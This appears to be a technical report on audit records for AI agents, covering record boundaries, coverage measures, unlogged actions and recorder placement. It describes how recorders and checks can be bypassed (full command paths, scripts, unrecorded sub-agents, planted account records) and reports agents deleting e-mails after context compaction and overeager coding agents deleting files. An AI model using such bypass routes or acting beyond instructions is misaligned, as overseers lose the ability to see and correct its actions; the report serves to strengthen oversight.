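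An operator usually can't see inside a tool that another company runs. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that each participating organisation sign the record of what its agents did within its systems. The signature commits the organisation to its account but doesn't prove that the actions happened. If the other company hasn't agreed to provide a signed record, the operator should say that its own record ends at the request to the outside tool.

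When people share an account with an agent, the entries exist but nobody knows whose they are. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) notes that if an agent acts with a person's credential, every later log shows the action as that person's. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a fintech startup where coding agents worked through employees' accounts. For 71 approvals of code changes, the records could not establish who had made the decision. A person may have made all of them, but the entries would look the same if an agent had.

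Counting entries would not reveal this problem, because all 71 are present. A firm whose agent shares an account with employees cannot test whether a record covers "everything the agent did". It can either give the agent its own account or widen the record's scope to everything done through the shared account, including the employees' actions.

The period a record covers can be a month, a single run or the history of one piece of work. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) uses the last of these. For software, it describes a signed statement for each commit (a saved set of code changes). The statement gives start and end times and can cite the logs of the agent sessions that edited the code. This helps a reviewer who starts from the commit, but it would leave out a session that read passwords without editing anything. The format also makes naming the parent session optional,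 so a sub-agent's log can be valid without identifying the session that started it.

A record that covers a calendar period needs a rule for actions that cross the period's start or end. For example, if an agent queues an e-mail at 23:59 and the gateway delivers it at 00:02, the harness's log and the gateway's log put it on different days. The firm should specify which time counts, or a later comparison of the logs will show an omission where there is none.

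### Which fields, and who writes them

A record with an entry for every action may still lack the detail needed to answer a question. Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, considers yes-or-no findings, such as whether protected data left a controlled environment. A log that gives only the action, its time and whether the system permitted it will show that the agent sent something, but not whether the content was protected or the recipient was outside that environment.

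Janssen argues that a record can answer a question only if it sorts events into the categories the question uses, such as "bank data" and "external address", and holds the relation on which the answer depends. To show whether information from a confidential folder reached a trading desk, for example, the record must link what one agent read to what another sent. A record can meet both requirements and still be false, so they are necessary but not sufficient. Janssen has published a protocol for testing the idea on panels of experts, but no results yet.

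Operators sometimes have good reason to leave out a field. *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* (2026) describes a log that records when the server declines a call and why, but never the arguments the model supplied, which keeps model-written text out of the server's audit vocabulary. For ten days of measurements, the researchers could see that a required value was missing from its place, but not where the model had put it. Privacy is another reason to record less. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) asks for entries that connect the original request, the permissions, the policy, the tool call and the data touched, while keeping the record as small as privacy requires. An operator who omits fields on purpose should list them with the boundary, so that readers don't mistake the omissions for faults.

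Different components can write different entries in the same record. In *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a separate component holds the agent's credentials, signs or refuses each request to an outside service, and records the request either way. Local file edits need no credential and bypass this component, so the agent's harness has to report them, and their entries carry the label "runtime-reported". Readers can then trust the two kinds of entry to different degrees, and the operator can claim that the record of service requests is complete without claiming the same for file edits.

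### Why the boundary comes before the reading

If the firm decides what the log should cover after opening it, it can choose a definition that the log already meets. An employee who finds no refusals in the log may decide that refusals were never meant to be there. Even an honest auditor may do this, because it is easy to infer what a log should contain from the entries it has.

One safeguard is to fix the boundary so that nobody can change it later. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, present K-Veritas, a tool that seals the records of computing experiments and can also record agents. Before an agent session begins, a server signs an opening entry, the *genesis*, which contains a rule D for which actions the record must hold. D might cover tool calls, file writes, messages and the creation of sub-agents. Keita and Homan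 describe the guarantee as "exactly as broad as D". An operator can't shrink D after an embarrassing run, but can choose a narrow D at the outset, and the signature will still be valid.

A reader also needs to know what the operator left out. Hsu and colleagues require each agent's profile to state the domains, actions, controls and users that it excludes. They also require separate lists of permitted and prohibited action classes, so that readers don't assume the operator made a decision about a class that appears on neither list.

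A narrow boundary is often the only one a firm can check, and using one isn't dishonest in itself. But the firm misleads customers if it claims to record more than it has checked, for example by verifying a log of delivered e-mails and telling them that it logs everything its agent does.

### Auditable claims and their verdicts

Zhao turns these choices into a definition. A claim about an agent is *auditable* if it specifies:

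- the policy and its version
- the actions and period it covers
- the records needed, which must be obtainable, and who writes each of them
- the rule for reaching a verdict

The claim "Our agent is safe" fails on all four. A claim that every action in scope met a policy receives the verdict *contradicted* if the records show that any of those actions broke it. The verdict is *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action in scope and that each one complied. Otherwise the verdict is *undecidable*, and the auditor names the missing record. Support requires evidence from outside the audited party's own log, for the reasons given in the earlier proof.

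In the teaching case mentioned earlier, whose records Zhao constructed without running an agent, a firm says that "a person approves every external email". An auditable version of this claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address from 1 to 31 March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. P-7 requires a *grant* (a permission from the firm's authorization server) that names the recipient and the attachment's hash. A signed-in person must approve the grant before the email goes out.

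The new claim is narrower than the old one. It covers only e-mails with attachments, and it allows a person to approve a batch for one recipient at once. It refers to three records, each written by a different system: the agent's log, the authorization server's log of grants and the mail gateway's log of deliveries. Zhao then examines the claim under five states of the evidence.

| State | Evidence | Finding on the e-mail | What it does to the March claim |
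| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Only the agent's configuration, which lets it e-mail any domain and includes an approval step | None | Undecidable |
| B | All three logs agree on the recipient and attachment, and the approval came four seconds before delivery | Complied | Undecidable until every other delivery also matches |
| C | The agent's log has a confirmation from its chat interface, the gateway delivered the e-mail, and the complete grant log has no grant | Violated P-7 | Contradicted |
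| D | The agent's log names no grant, and the server's log for that hour is lost | Undecidable | Gives neither support nor refutation |
| E | The agent's signed log lists three e-mails and the gateway lists four | Undecidable for the fourth | Gives neither support nor refutation |

In State A, the auditor has a description of what the agent could do but no record of what it did. For example, an approval step in the configuration is not evidence that anyone approved an e-mail in March.

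State C depends on the policy's wording. The chat interface logged a confirmation under a user's account, and the e-mail might have complied with a policy that accepted such confirmations. It did not comply with P-7, which requires a grant from the server. If the auditor could choose the policy after seeing the logs, the same records could lead to either verdict.

State E is the mismatch with the gateway described earlier. The claim covers e-mails that "the agent sent", so the auditor can't tell whether the fourth e-mail is in scope without knowing whether the agent or a person sharing its account sent it. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits, so its error rate and cost are unknown.

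### Measuring coverage and detail

In the appendix to *Auditable Agents*, Nian and colleagues define measures of how much of a run a record holds. The measures apply to policy-relevant actions, which the operator specifies. The *action coverage rate* is the share of these actions for which the record preserves at least one field. *Record fidelity* is the share of required fields that the record preserves for each covered action, averaged across the covered actions.

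Suppose an agent takes 20 policy-relevant actions and the log has entries for 18. Each action needs five fields: the time, the tool, the recipient, the content and the approver. The 18 entries should therefore hold 90 fields, but they hold only 75.

Action coverage rate = 18 / 20 = 0.90

Record fidelity = 75 / 90 ≈ 0.83

The two missing actions don't lower the fidelity, because they are not in its denominator. Over the whole run, the log contains 75 of 100 required fields. Reporting only one of the measures can mislead. For example, a log that contains only the entry "tool called", repeated 20 times, has full coverage but a fidelity of 0.20.

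Which fields are missing may matter more than how many. Suppose 15 of the 18 entries describe e-mails, the other three describe file edits, and every e-mail entry lacks the recipient. The auditor then can't check a ban on writing to competitors, a limit of one reminder per customer, or any other rule that depends on the recipient. If the same 15 entries lacked the time instead, the fidelity would still be 0.83, but the auditor could check the ban.

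Nian and colleagues' proposition is that if a policy requires a field that is missing from every step that could help decide the policy, the result is undecidable. Logging more events of the same kind doesn't help. A policy can also be uncheckable when the proposition doesn't apply. If one of the 15 e-mail entries listed a recipient, the field would no longer be missing from every step, but the auditor still couldn't check the other 14.

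Two further measures divide a run into segments, each an unbroken stretch of steps in one phase, such as planning, approval or a retry. *Lifecycle phase coverage* is the share of segments whose existence and phase a reader can infer from the record. *Gap burden* is the total size of the unobserved segments, in steps or in time. With 90% phase coverage, the missing segments could contain one step or a thousand, and only the gap burden would show the difference.

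The overnight run might divide into four segments: gathering information, delegating, the blocked attempt and sending. A log that omits the blocked attempt has a phase coverage of 3/4 and a gap burden of one step. The gap burden is small even though the log is missing the most informative event of the night, because none of these measures weights an action by its importance. There is also no evidence on what scores are good enough. Nian and colleagues define an auditable run by thresholds but let each operator set them.

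With a real agent, the log would supply the 18 in the example, but the total of 20, like Brömme's N, would have to come from elsewhere. The operator also decides which actions are relevant, and if none are, the coverage rate is 1 by convention. A published rate of 100% therefore means little unless readers also know how relevance was defined and where the total came from.

### "Did not happen" and "was not recorded"

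If a log has no approval phase, either no approval took place or nobody recorded it. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that phase coverage can't distinguish these cases when a gap is unexplained. They suggest that the harness may have to mark the start and end of each phase, but they treat this as an open problem.

The harness can write a marker when a phase opens and another when it closes. If both are present with nothing between them, this indicates that the recorder was working at the start and end of the phase and that no action reached it. An opening marker alone suggests a crash or a lost closing marker. If both are absent, the phase may never have begun, or the recorder may have been off the whole time.

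Some systems already check pairs of this kind. In the session record of *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), every entry must lie between the start and end markers of a turn, and every tool call must have exactly one result with the same identifier. This check detects a call without a result, but it passes if the harness recorded neither the call nor its result.

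Markers for whole runs are simpler and still useful. The database log in *What Stops a Small Language Model From Driving a Database Agent* records the start and finish of every run. The script that launched the tests once reported 48 completed runs in a minute when it had run none. Because every real run leaves a start entry, the missing entries were evidence that these runs had not happened.

A recorder can also emit a regular signal while it is working. *Agent Authenticator* uses a signed "heartbeat", so an administrator who stops the recorder leaves a detectable gap. A steady heartbeat is evidence that the recorder was running, but an agent that bypassed the recorder would not interrupt the heartbeat.

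K-Veritas extends the idea to groups of agents. The genesis opens the session and a signed *seal* closes it. In between, each entry names the agent that acted and the top-level agent it belongs to. When an agent creates a sub-agent, the entry also records the new sub-agent's identifier. From these entries, a reader can rebuild the tree of sub-agents under each top-level agent. If the tree contains sub-agent 7 but the log has no entries by it, the reader knows to investigate that branch.

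An empty branch could still mean either that the sub-agent took no action that D covers or that its actions bypassed the recorder, and one seal for the whole session doesn't show which. Keita and Homan rule out the bypass by requiring the recorder to commit an entry before any covered action takes effect. Their guarantee therefore depends on agents having no other way to produce those effects. If an agent created a sub-agent without going through the recorder, the tree would have no branch for that sub-agent.

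To conclude that something did not happen, an auditor has to know where it would have been recorded. *GroundEval* (2026), a test for AI agents, applies a similar rule in its scoring. In one question, the agent must say whether anyone wrote a review after a particular incident. An agent that correctly answers "no" still loses marks if it didn't search the places where the review should have been. Likewise, before concluding that the harness refused no e-mails during the overnight run, an auditor should identify the log that would hold a refusal, confirm that it covers the whole night and check that the harness records refusals in it. The SWE-agent harness, for example, leaves refusals out.

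A better remedy is to record when an action is not carried out. In Wang (2026), *Proof-Carrying Agent Actions*, an action that a rule blocks or a person holds for approval produces its own closing record, a proof of non-execution. The 01:15 refusal would then have an entry showing that the e-mail was not sent and why. Without such an entry, the operator may not know enough to act safely. *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves capacity on another company's network and then changes its plan. If the log has no entry for cancelling the reservation, the operator doesn't know whether it still stands.

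### Completeness within a known action

Wang also defines a *receipt-completeness ratio*, which is calculated for one action at a time and is different from a coverage rate. The surrounding software may issue a receipt at up to four stages of an action: before the model's input, before the tool runs, after it runs and before the output. The ratio is the fraction of expected stages that have a receipt. If the software should issue all four receipts but issues only three, the ratio is 0.75.

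Wang tested the system on 96 traces, made by replaying 24 scenarios in four kinds of agent software. The ratio came to 0.516, meaning nearly half of the expected receipts were missing. Wang attributes the low figure to the mix of software, some of which lets the recorder intervene before an action and some of which only supplies evidence afterwards. On the same traces, the checks that the stored proof was stable and ready for replay both scored 1.000, so a record can pass both checks and still be missing many receipts. Outsiders can't recompute these figures because Wang keeps the full scenarios private.

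Wang's formula calculates a ratio only for actions that the system learned of, so missed actions don't lower the average, and the 0.516 doesn't mean that the system missed half of the agents' actions. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, and the recorder sees nine of them and collects all four receipts for each. The average receipt completeness is 1, though the action coverage rate is 0.9. If the recorder instead learns of all ten but collects only two of the four receipts for each, the coverage rate is 1 and the average receipt completeness is 0.5.

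## Which actions and details go unrecorded

Information can be lost at any point between a tool call and its log entry, and some of what an agent does involves no tool call. A coverage rate doesn't show why an action has no entry. The table lists where losses occur, with invented examples from the wholesale firm.

| Where the loss occurs | Example | What the harness's log still shows |
| --- | --- | --- |
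| Inside a tool | The PDF converter leaves a second copy in a shared folder | A successful conversion |
| In a process that the tool started | A script starts another program, which uploads a file | The command that ran the script |
| In a tool outside the recorder's view | The agent edits a file with a built-in editor, but the firm logs only shell commands | Nothing |
| In the harness's own decisions | The harness refuses the 01:15 e-mail | Only the 01:16 e-mail |
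| In the choice of fields | The entry for a database query omits the query's text | That some query ran |
| Between agents | The second agent's queries carry no link to the request behind them | That the first agent asked for help |
| In the agent's context or memory | A summary drops an instruction to ask before sending | A sent e-mail, with no sign that the instruction had disappeared |
| After logging | A provider deletes its copy of the refused call | Nothing, if the harness never kept its own |

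Entries can also disappear when a logging service fails or overflows.

### Effects missing from a tool's result

A tool can have effects that its result does not describe. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) took 52 cases of known vulnerabilities in open-source tools and their dependencies, and built a complete agent task to trigger each one. In 51 cases the vulnerability had a security-relevant effect, such as reading a file outside the permitted folder. They then traced each effect through the layers of software between the tool and the model to find the furthest point at which it was still visible.

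| Furthest point at which the effect was visible | Effects |
| --- | --- |
| The input that the model received | 32 (62.7%) |
| The tool's returned result, before the harness finished processing it | 15 (29.4%) |
| The underlying software, files or outside services only | 4 (7.8%) |

Nineteen effects therefore never reached the model. In nine cases, the harness removed or replaced the relevant text or fields. In six, it lost the effect when converting an image or other embedded data into a different form. In the other four, the tool left the effect out of its result.

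The study measured what the model could see, and a harness may log more. The counts indicate how much the evidence in a log depends on where the harness copies its data. A log of the model's input could contain evidence of at most 32 of the 51 effects, and a log of the tools' unprocessed results could contain evidence of 47. Evidence of the other four would be missing from both. Because the researchers triggered the vulnerabilities on purpose, these shares don't estimate how often ordinary tool calls have unreported effects.

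They also ran five harnesses inside ARIS, an open-source system for automated research. Of 25 vulnerabilities that normal use could reach, nine produced effects the researchers could confirm, and four of those effects left no sign in the tool's result. In one case, an agent saved a screenshot to a path from a configuration file. The path led outside the intended folder, but the faulty tool wrote the file there anyway. An entry containing the path would show where the agent asked to save the file, but the researchers had to inspect the file system to confirm where the tool had put it.

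Even a visible change can be hard to connect to an action. In a separate test, Ji and colleagues compared their detection system with an older one that follows the data tools return. The older system missed all ten effects that never appeared in a tool's result. Theirs found nine and missed the tenth because it couldn't reliably link a change in an outside resource to the call that caused it. An auditor who finds an unexpected file the next morning has the same difficulty tracing it to an action.

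### Work done by child processes

When an agent runs a script through its shell tool, the script can start other processes. The harness usually logs the command and any text that comes back, so a child process that prints nothing adds nothing to the entry. If that process keeps running in the background, it can also act after the harness has marked the call as finished.

Suppose the wholesale firm's agent runs `python reconcile.py`, and the script uploads a spreadsheet to an outside server. The log contains the command, an exit code of zero and perhaps the word "done". It includes the script's file name but not its text, which the logs in Theodoro's experiments with batch tools did include. If someone has edited or deleted the script by morning, the firm can't tell from the log what the command did.

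### Tools that never pass through the shell

Coding agents often have built-in tools for reading, searching and editing files. These tools run inside the harness, so a recorder attached to the shell doesn't capture what they do. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had to solve this problem to test whether agents do more than a user asked, such as deleting the only copy of a password file when told to tidy a folder. They carried out about 7,500 runs across 500 scenarios, using four commercial and open-source agent products.

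The researchers first placed a *shim*, a small program that intercepts and records commands, in front of 31 sensitive shell commands, including `rm`, which deletes files, and `curl`, which transfers data over a network. The shim missed the agents' internal Read, Edit, Write and Grep (text search) tools, so the researchers also collected each product's own stream of events. They converted both sets of records into one format and compared hashes of the files before and after each run.

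These sources have different weaknesses. A shim of this kind works only when the shell looks up a command by name, so an agent can avoid it by giving the program's full path. A Python script can also delete a file without calling `rm`. The harness produces the event stream, so the stream can't be used to check the harness independently. File hashes reveal a lasting change however it was made, but they don't identify who made it. They also miss files that the agent only read, files it created and deleted during the run, and messages it sent.

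Even with both channels, the test recorded no cases of several kinds of overreach. One possible reason, according to Qu and colleagues, is that agents acted on targets the recorder didn't observe, such as a remote service. A count of zero for those kinds is therefore weak evidence that the agents behaved well.

### Refusals, retries and approvals

Between tool calls, a harness may reject a badly formed reply, repeat a request that timed out, switch to a backup tool or wait for a person's approval. If it logs only successful tool calls, it records none of these decisions. The refusals missing from SWE-agent's logs are one example.

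When a log omits a retry, it can hide the fact that an action took effect twice, as well as the failed attempt. Suppose a harness sends a payment request and the bank processes it, but the confirmation never arrives. The harness sends the request again and this time receives a confirmation. If it logs the two attempts as one successful call, the log shows only one of the two payments the bank made. Omitting a fallback hides the fact that the harness switched to a different method. For example, the log may show that a file reached a customer, but not that the approved file-transfer service failed and the harness used a less secure one.

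Approvals are harder to study because an auditor must establish whether anyone had a chance to give one. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) examined the recorded runs that come with three public safety tests. It found explicit approvals in none of 6,899 runs from AgentDojo, 6 of 483 from STAC and 2 of 571 from R-Judge.

No approvals were missing from AgentDojo's records, because each run has a single user message, at the start, and the user never had an opportunity to approve a later action. STAC allows further user messages. Searching the users' text instead of tool names raised the number of runs with permission-granting language from 6 to 39. But only three runs had the permission before the harmful step, when it could have authorized anything.

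The comparison set was 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents whose rules require the user's confirmation before any change. In 1,039 runs, the user gave explicit permission before the agent made a change. None of the test's 26 tools was an approval tool, so all of these approvals were in the conversation, and a log of only tool calls would have omitted them. These are test collections, so they can't show how often companies lose approvals, but they show that the choice of format can remove every approval.

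### Missing arguments and results

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, gives the example of a log that records a database call without the query or the returned data. If the wholesale firm's log omitted these details, nobody could tell whether the 01:04 query fetched one customer's invoices or everyone's. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of logging methods, concludes that identifiers, timestamps and status codes are not enough without the matching inputs and results.

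Kekatos and colleagues counted how often the three sets of test runs contained such details.

| Detail | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | None | None | None |

Some of these figures are low because many actions have no recipient. This doesn't explain the missing timestamps, since the harness can record the time of every call.

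The researchers then measured how the gaps affected attack detection. They wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval or confirmation for one type of risky action, and applied them to the AgentDojo runs. Because the record contained no approvals, the rules flagged every action of a listed type, which caught 70.1% of successful attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs. For payments in the banking tasks, the researchers replaced the general rule with one that used the payee's identity to flag only payments to accounts that hadn't appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 11 of 25 harmless runs to 6, and the detection rate for successful attacks fell from 79.2% to 70.0%. They couldn't test a rule that depended on approvals, because none of the 1,545 banking runs contained an approval.

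Some checks also work only if the log links each result to the call that produced it. An attacker could defeat the payee rule by planting a line, in an e-mail for example, that looked like a genuine account record. This made 94% of the suspicious payments appear to go to known payees. When the researchers accepted an account record only as the answer to a lookup that the agent had made, the attack stopped working and detection stayed the same.

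### Handovers between agents

When one agent hands work to another, each agent's log can be complete for that agent and still omit what passed between them. *Auditable Agents* gives an example in which the log omits both the handover and the second agent's choice of an outside company's add-on during the run, so the reader can't tell how that company's code became involved.

The text of a request from one agent to another can also be lost. In the overnight run, the second agent returned a spreadsheet with bank account numbers in it, and only the text of the first agent's request would show whether it asked for them or the second agent added them unasked. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes that each handover entry include the task, the source of the inputs, the permissions passed on, and the returned result with its hash. If the refusal of the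 01:15 call also had an entry, the firm could use the hash to check whether the spreadsheet in that call was the one the second agent returned.

### Changes to the agent's context and memory

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. When a long run approaches that limit, the harness replaces the older history with a summary, which is called *compaction*. The harness does this without a tool call, so a log of tool calls has no entry for it.

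Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest e-mails for deletion and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the history passed 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the harness compacted it. The agent then received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorize any deletion. It deleted e-mails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 of them afterwards.

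The summary had dropped the user's instruction in 75 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted e-mails in 28 of those 75 sessions (37%) and in 2 of the other 25 (8%). Repeating the instruction right after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so losing the instruction wasn't the only cause of the deletions. In broader tests, the summarizing methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions. Storing the instructions separately and adding them back to the summary kept more than 90%.

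An investigator's conclusion depends on which version of the history the harness saved. If it saved only the summary, the record shows deletions and no instruction against them. If it saved only the original conversation, the agent appears to have ignored an instruction in its input. The investigator needs both versions, and the time of the compaction, to see that the instruction was no longer in the model's input when the agent made the deletions.

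Shah and Kathrotia extend this point to eight kinds of *state transfer*, in which the harness moves information between the model's input, the history of the run, long-term memory and the outside world. One is *memory consolidation*, where the harness merges notes from earlier work. A note that "an unverified e-mail gives the supplier's new account as 1234" might become "the supplier's account is 1234". If the harness doesn't record the merge, a later payment to that account appears to be based on an established fact. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that found memory consolidation dropped such qualifications in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model.

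Rollback, in which the harness returns to an earlier state after a mistake, creates two further gaps. First, it removes the abandoned steps from the run's history. If that history is also the audit log, the entry for an e-mail sent during those steps disappears, even though the e-mail has already arrived. Second, the server that runs the model may keep calculations from the abandoned steps. In another study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, these calculations changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases. The abandoned text was absent from the new request, so a full copy of every request would not have revealed the cause.

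Shah and Kathrotia built a recorder to test whether records of state transfers help, and ran 240 multi-step scenarios. Half were harmless, and each of the others contained one of six kinds of planted fault, such as a lost instruction, an approval reused after a rollback or a sub-agent exceeding its permissions.

| Record | Faults detected (of 120) | False alarms (of 120) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 |
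| Standard trace of the run's stages | 28 | 42 |
| State transfers, with checks that need no model | 110 | 0 |
| State transfers, with all checks | 118 | 0 |

The standard trace raised many false alarms because it kept no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked unauthorized. The simpler checks on state transfers missed instructions that were lost when they were reworded in a summary, and detecting most of these losses required a model.

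The same researchers designed the recorder and planted the faults, and the faults matched the transfers it records. The results are good evidence that a log of tool calls can't reveal these faults, but weaker evidence that the recorder would catch 98% of faults in ordinary use. The recorder added little overhead, with entries averaging 524 bytes and median delays of 12.5 to 81.6 microseconds, depending on the transfer. It doesn't record any action that an agent takes through a route the harness doesn't log.

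### Records that expire or belong to another company

Some records are made during a run but deleted before someone needs them. OpenAI keeps data from calls to its models for 30 days by default, according to Darinor's security blog post *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026). Customers with zero-retention terms have no such copy. Retention periods differ between providers and contracts, so a firm has to check its own terms.

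If the customer complains six weeks after the overnight run, a provider that keeps calls for 30 days will have deleted its copy of the refused 01:15 call. Under a zero-retention contract, the provider keeps no copy, which protects the customer's data but leaves nobody outside the firm able to confirm the refusal at any point.

Unequal retention periods cause a less obvious loss. Suppose the firm keeps its harness's log for a year and its mail gateway's log for 90 days. After 90 days, the harness's log still passes every check of its seal, but the firm can no longer test whether it is complete, because the gateway's list of deliveries is gone. An agent's long-term memory creates a similar problem. Shah and Kathrotia advise keeping the parts of a run's history that fed into the memory for as long as the memory itself, because otherwise nobody can trace a remembered claim to its source.

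Several providers also don't release a model's reasoning, as Darinor points out, and some hide the stored calculations that can survive a rollback. Darinor recommends saving the model's full input and the descriptions of its tools, so that a reviewer has something to work from if the reasoning is unavailable. Shah and Kathrotia's recorder flags hidden server state in the entry, so a reader at least knows that something is missing.

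### Recovering authorship from the text

If the logs are gone, the text that the agents produced may still contain some evidence. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) presents *implicit execution tracing*, a way to identify which agent wrote each part of a document. It works only if each agent is given a secret key before the run. The key slightly shifts the probabilities that a language model uses to choose each token, in a pattern distinctive to that agent. An auditor who holds the keys later moves a window along the text, scores each stretch against every agent's pattern, and marks a boundary where the match changes.

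In tests on conversations among four to six agents, the method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. A statistical method that compared the text with samples typical of each agent, without any hidden signal, assigned 72.9% to 76.6% correctly.

In a separate test, researchers used transcripts of failed tasks to try to identify which agent was responsible for the failure, which is harder than identifying who wrote a passage. With the agents' names intact, three procedures for analysing the signed transcripts identified the right agent in 33.13% to 54.16% of cases. After the researchers removed the names, accuracy was 21.51% to 24.45% with the hidden signal and 0% to 4.17% without it. The signal therefore recovered only part of the accuracy lost with the names.

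The method assumes that every agent cooperates when it writes. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the researchers did not test agents that try to remove or forge it. The method also recovers only the order in which the agents' contributions appear in the final text, which may differ from the order in which the agents worked or communicated.

Above all, the signal identifies who wrote a sentence, not whether the sentence is true. If a report states that an agent deleted the duplicate invoices, the auditor may learn which agent wrote that, but must check the database to find out whether the invoices are gone. The method also cannot detect actions that leave no words in the surviving text. In the overnight run, it might show that the second agent wrote a paragraph of the PDF, but it could not recover that agent's three database queries. It also could not show whether the harness had refused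 another e-mail a minute before the one sent at 01:16, because the sent e-mail would carry the same signal either way.

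## Where to place the recorder so that actions must pass it

An investigator can rarely reconstruct an unrecorded action, so a firm that wants a complete record has to put its recorder on a path that every action must take. Access checks in computer security posed the same problem. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, advised the US Air Force on letting people with different security clearances share one computer when some of them might be malicious. Because these users could write and run their own programs, the system had to check everything those programs tried to reach, as well as checking the users at login.

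### The reference monitor

Anderson's answer was the *reference monitor*. Whenever a program refers to another program, to data or to a device, the system compares the request with a list of what that program's user may do. The hardware and software that make the comparison must meet three requirements:

- nobody can tamper with them
- they run on every reference (they are "always invoked")
- they are small enough for people to analyse and test completely

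GCOS III, an operating system of the time, failed all three. The hardware checked that each user's program stayed within its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write a file, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. Counting the operating system as part of the check would not have solved the problem, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many for anyone to verify, and testers had repeatedly broken into it. Anderson concluded from the second requirement that any program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism and must be as tamper-proof and verifiable as the rest.

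A recorder needs the same properties even if it never refuses anything. Let *V* be the set of actions that pass the recorder, and assume it writes an entry for each of them. The record is then complete (*A* ⊆ *R*) exactly when every action it should cover passes the recorder (*A* ⊆ *V*), which is what "always invoked" means. The other two properties keep this condition true and let an outsider confirm it. How to handle a failure of the recorder itself is a separate design choice.

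Actions can bypass a check even when nobody is attacking it. *Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) measured a commercial product whose agents either work freely on a task or follow a fixed procedure. Only the authorization step for free tasks calls the code that decides whether a tool call needs approval. That code ran 34 times in a ten-round test on free tasks, but it never ran during a fixed procedure for writing quarterly reports. The product wrote audit entries in both modes, so the entries did not show that the approval check was working.

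### Four recording points

A firm can place the recorder at a hook in the harness, in a library around each tool, at a gateway on the network, or in the operating system's kernel. These placements would produce very different entries for the two e-mails in the overnight run.

| Recording point | 01:15, refused e-mail | 01:16, sent e-mail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hook in the harness | Tool, recipient, spreadsheet and refusal, if the hook runs before the firm's rule | Tool, recipient and the option to attach a PDF |
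| Library around the e-mail tool | Nothing | The arguments the tool received and the result it returned |
| Mail gateway | Nothing | Sending account, recipient, attachment's hash and delivery |
| Kernel | No sign of an e-mail | A process opened a file and connected to the gateway's address |

A *hook* is a function that the harness calls at a fixed moment, such as just before it runs a tool. It receives the tool's name and arguments, along with any other context the harness has, such as which user's request the agent is working on. In *ElephantBroker* (2026), a plugin uses such a hook to check each call before the tool executes. If the plugin blocks the call, the tool never runs and the agent gets an error message with the reason. A hook at this point is the best place to record what the agent was trying to do, but it can't record what happens inside scripts such as `reconcile.py` or anything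 the harness does without calling the hook.

*ElephantBroker* pairs its hook with a proxy between the agent and the model's provider. The proxy scans the prompts and the model's replies, so it can catch tool calls that get past the hook. A recording proxy in this position would have given the wholesale firm its own copy of the 01:15 call, which otherwise only the provider might have kept. The next prompt would normally contain the harness's message that it had refused the call. The proxy could record that message but couldn't confirm that it was true.

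A library wrapped around each tool can record the arguments that reach the tool and add the result when the tool returns. It also records calls from other programs that use the same library, such as a script the agent wrote. It usually has less information about the purpose of a call, since an e-mail tool needs a recipient and a file but not the user's original request. It misses refused calls and calls to unwrapped tools, and a script can bypass it by sending an e-mail with different code.

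A gateway intercepts requests on their way to a service and records the requested action and whether it let the request through. *Governed MCP* (2026) describes a gateway for agents' tool calls. After each decision, the gateway stores the time, the agent, the tool, a hash of the arguments, the verdict, the layer of checks that reached it, and the previous entry's hash. Because the log contains only a hash of the arguments, an auditor can confirm a suspected recipient but can't read the recipient from the log. The gateway stores entries in a ring buffer, a fixed block of memory in which new entries eventually overwrite the oldest, so keeping a long record requires copying them elsewhere.

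A gateway can serve several kinds of agent software, but it can't record local file edits and may not record why the agent made a request. If the gateway doesn't decrypt encrypted traffic, the entry may contain little more than a destination and an amount of data.

*Mandato* (2026) proposes a useful test for a recording proxy. The researchers would restart the proxy and interrupt its decision service while an agent worked, then calculate what share of the calls that reached the services behind the proxy also appeared in the log. The total would come from those services, so calls missing from the log would still be counted. The target is 100%, and the researchers would treat any gap as a defect. They have so far published only the plan.

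The kernel is the part of the operating system that controls files, processes and network connections. Programs access these through *system calls*, and a recorder in the kernel can log each call, along with the process that made it, the time, and the file or network address involved. It can therefore catch the child processes and unwrapped tools that the other recorders miss. But an entry showing that process 4127 wrote to a file doesn't identify the agent, the tool call or the instruction behind it. An agent's decision to ask for approval, or a harness's decision to refuse a call, may not produce a distinctive system call.

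### Aegis and what interception tests leave out

The most detailed figures for recording before a tool runs come from Aegis, which Nian and colleagues use to show that such recording is practical. Aegis sits between the model's choice of a tool call and the software that carries it out. It extracts the text from the call's arguments, scans it for signs of risk, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person. It then stores the tool's name, full arguments, output, time and policy decision in a signed hash chain. Blocked and pending calls have their own entries, so Aegis would have recorded the 01:15 refusal if its rules had produced it.

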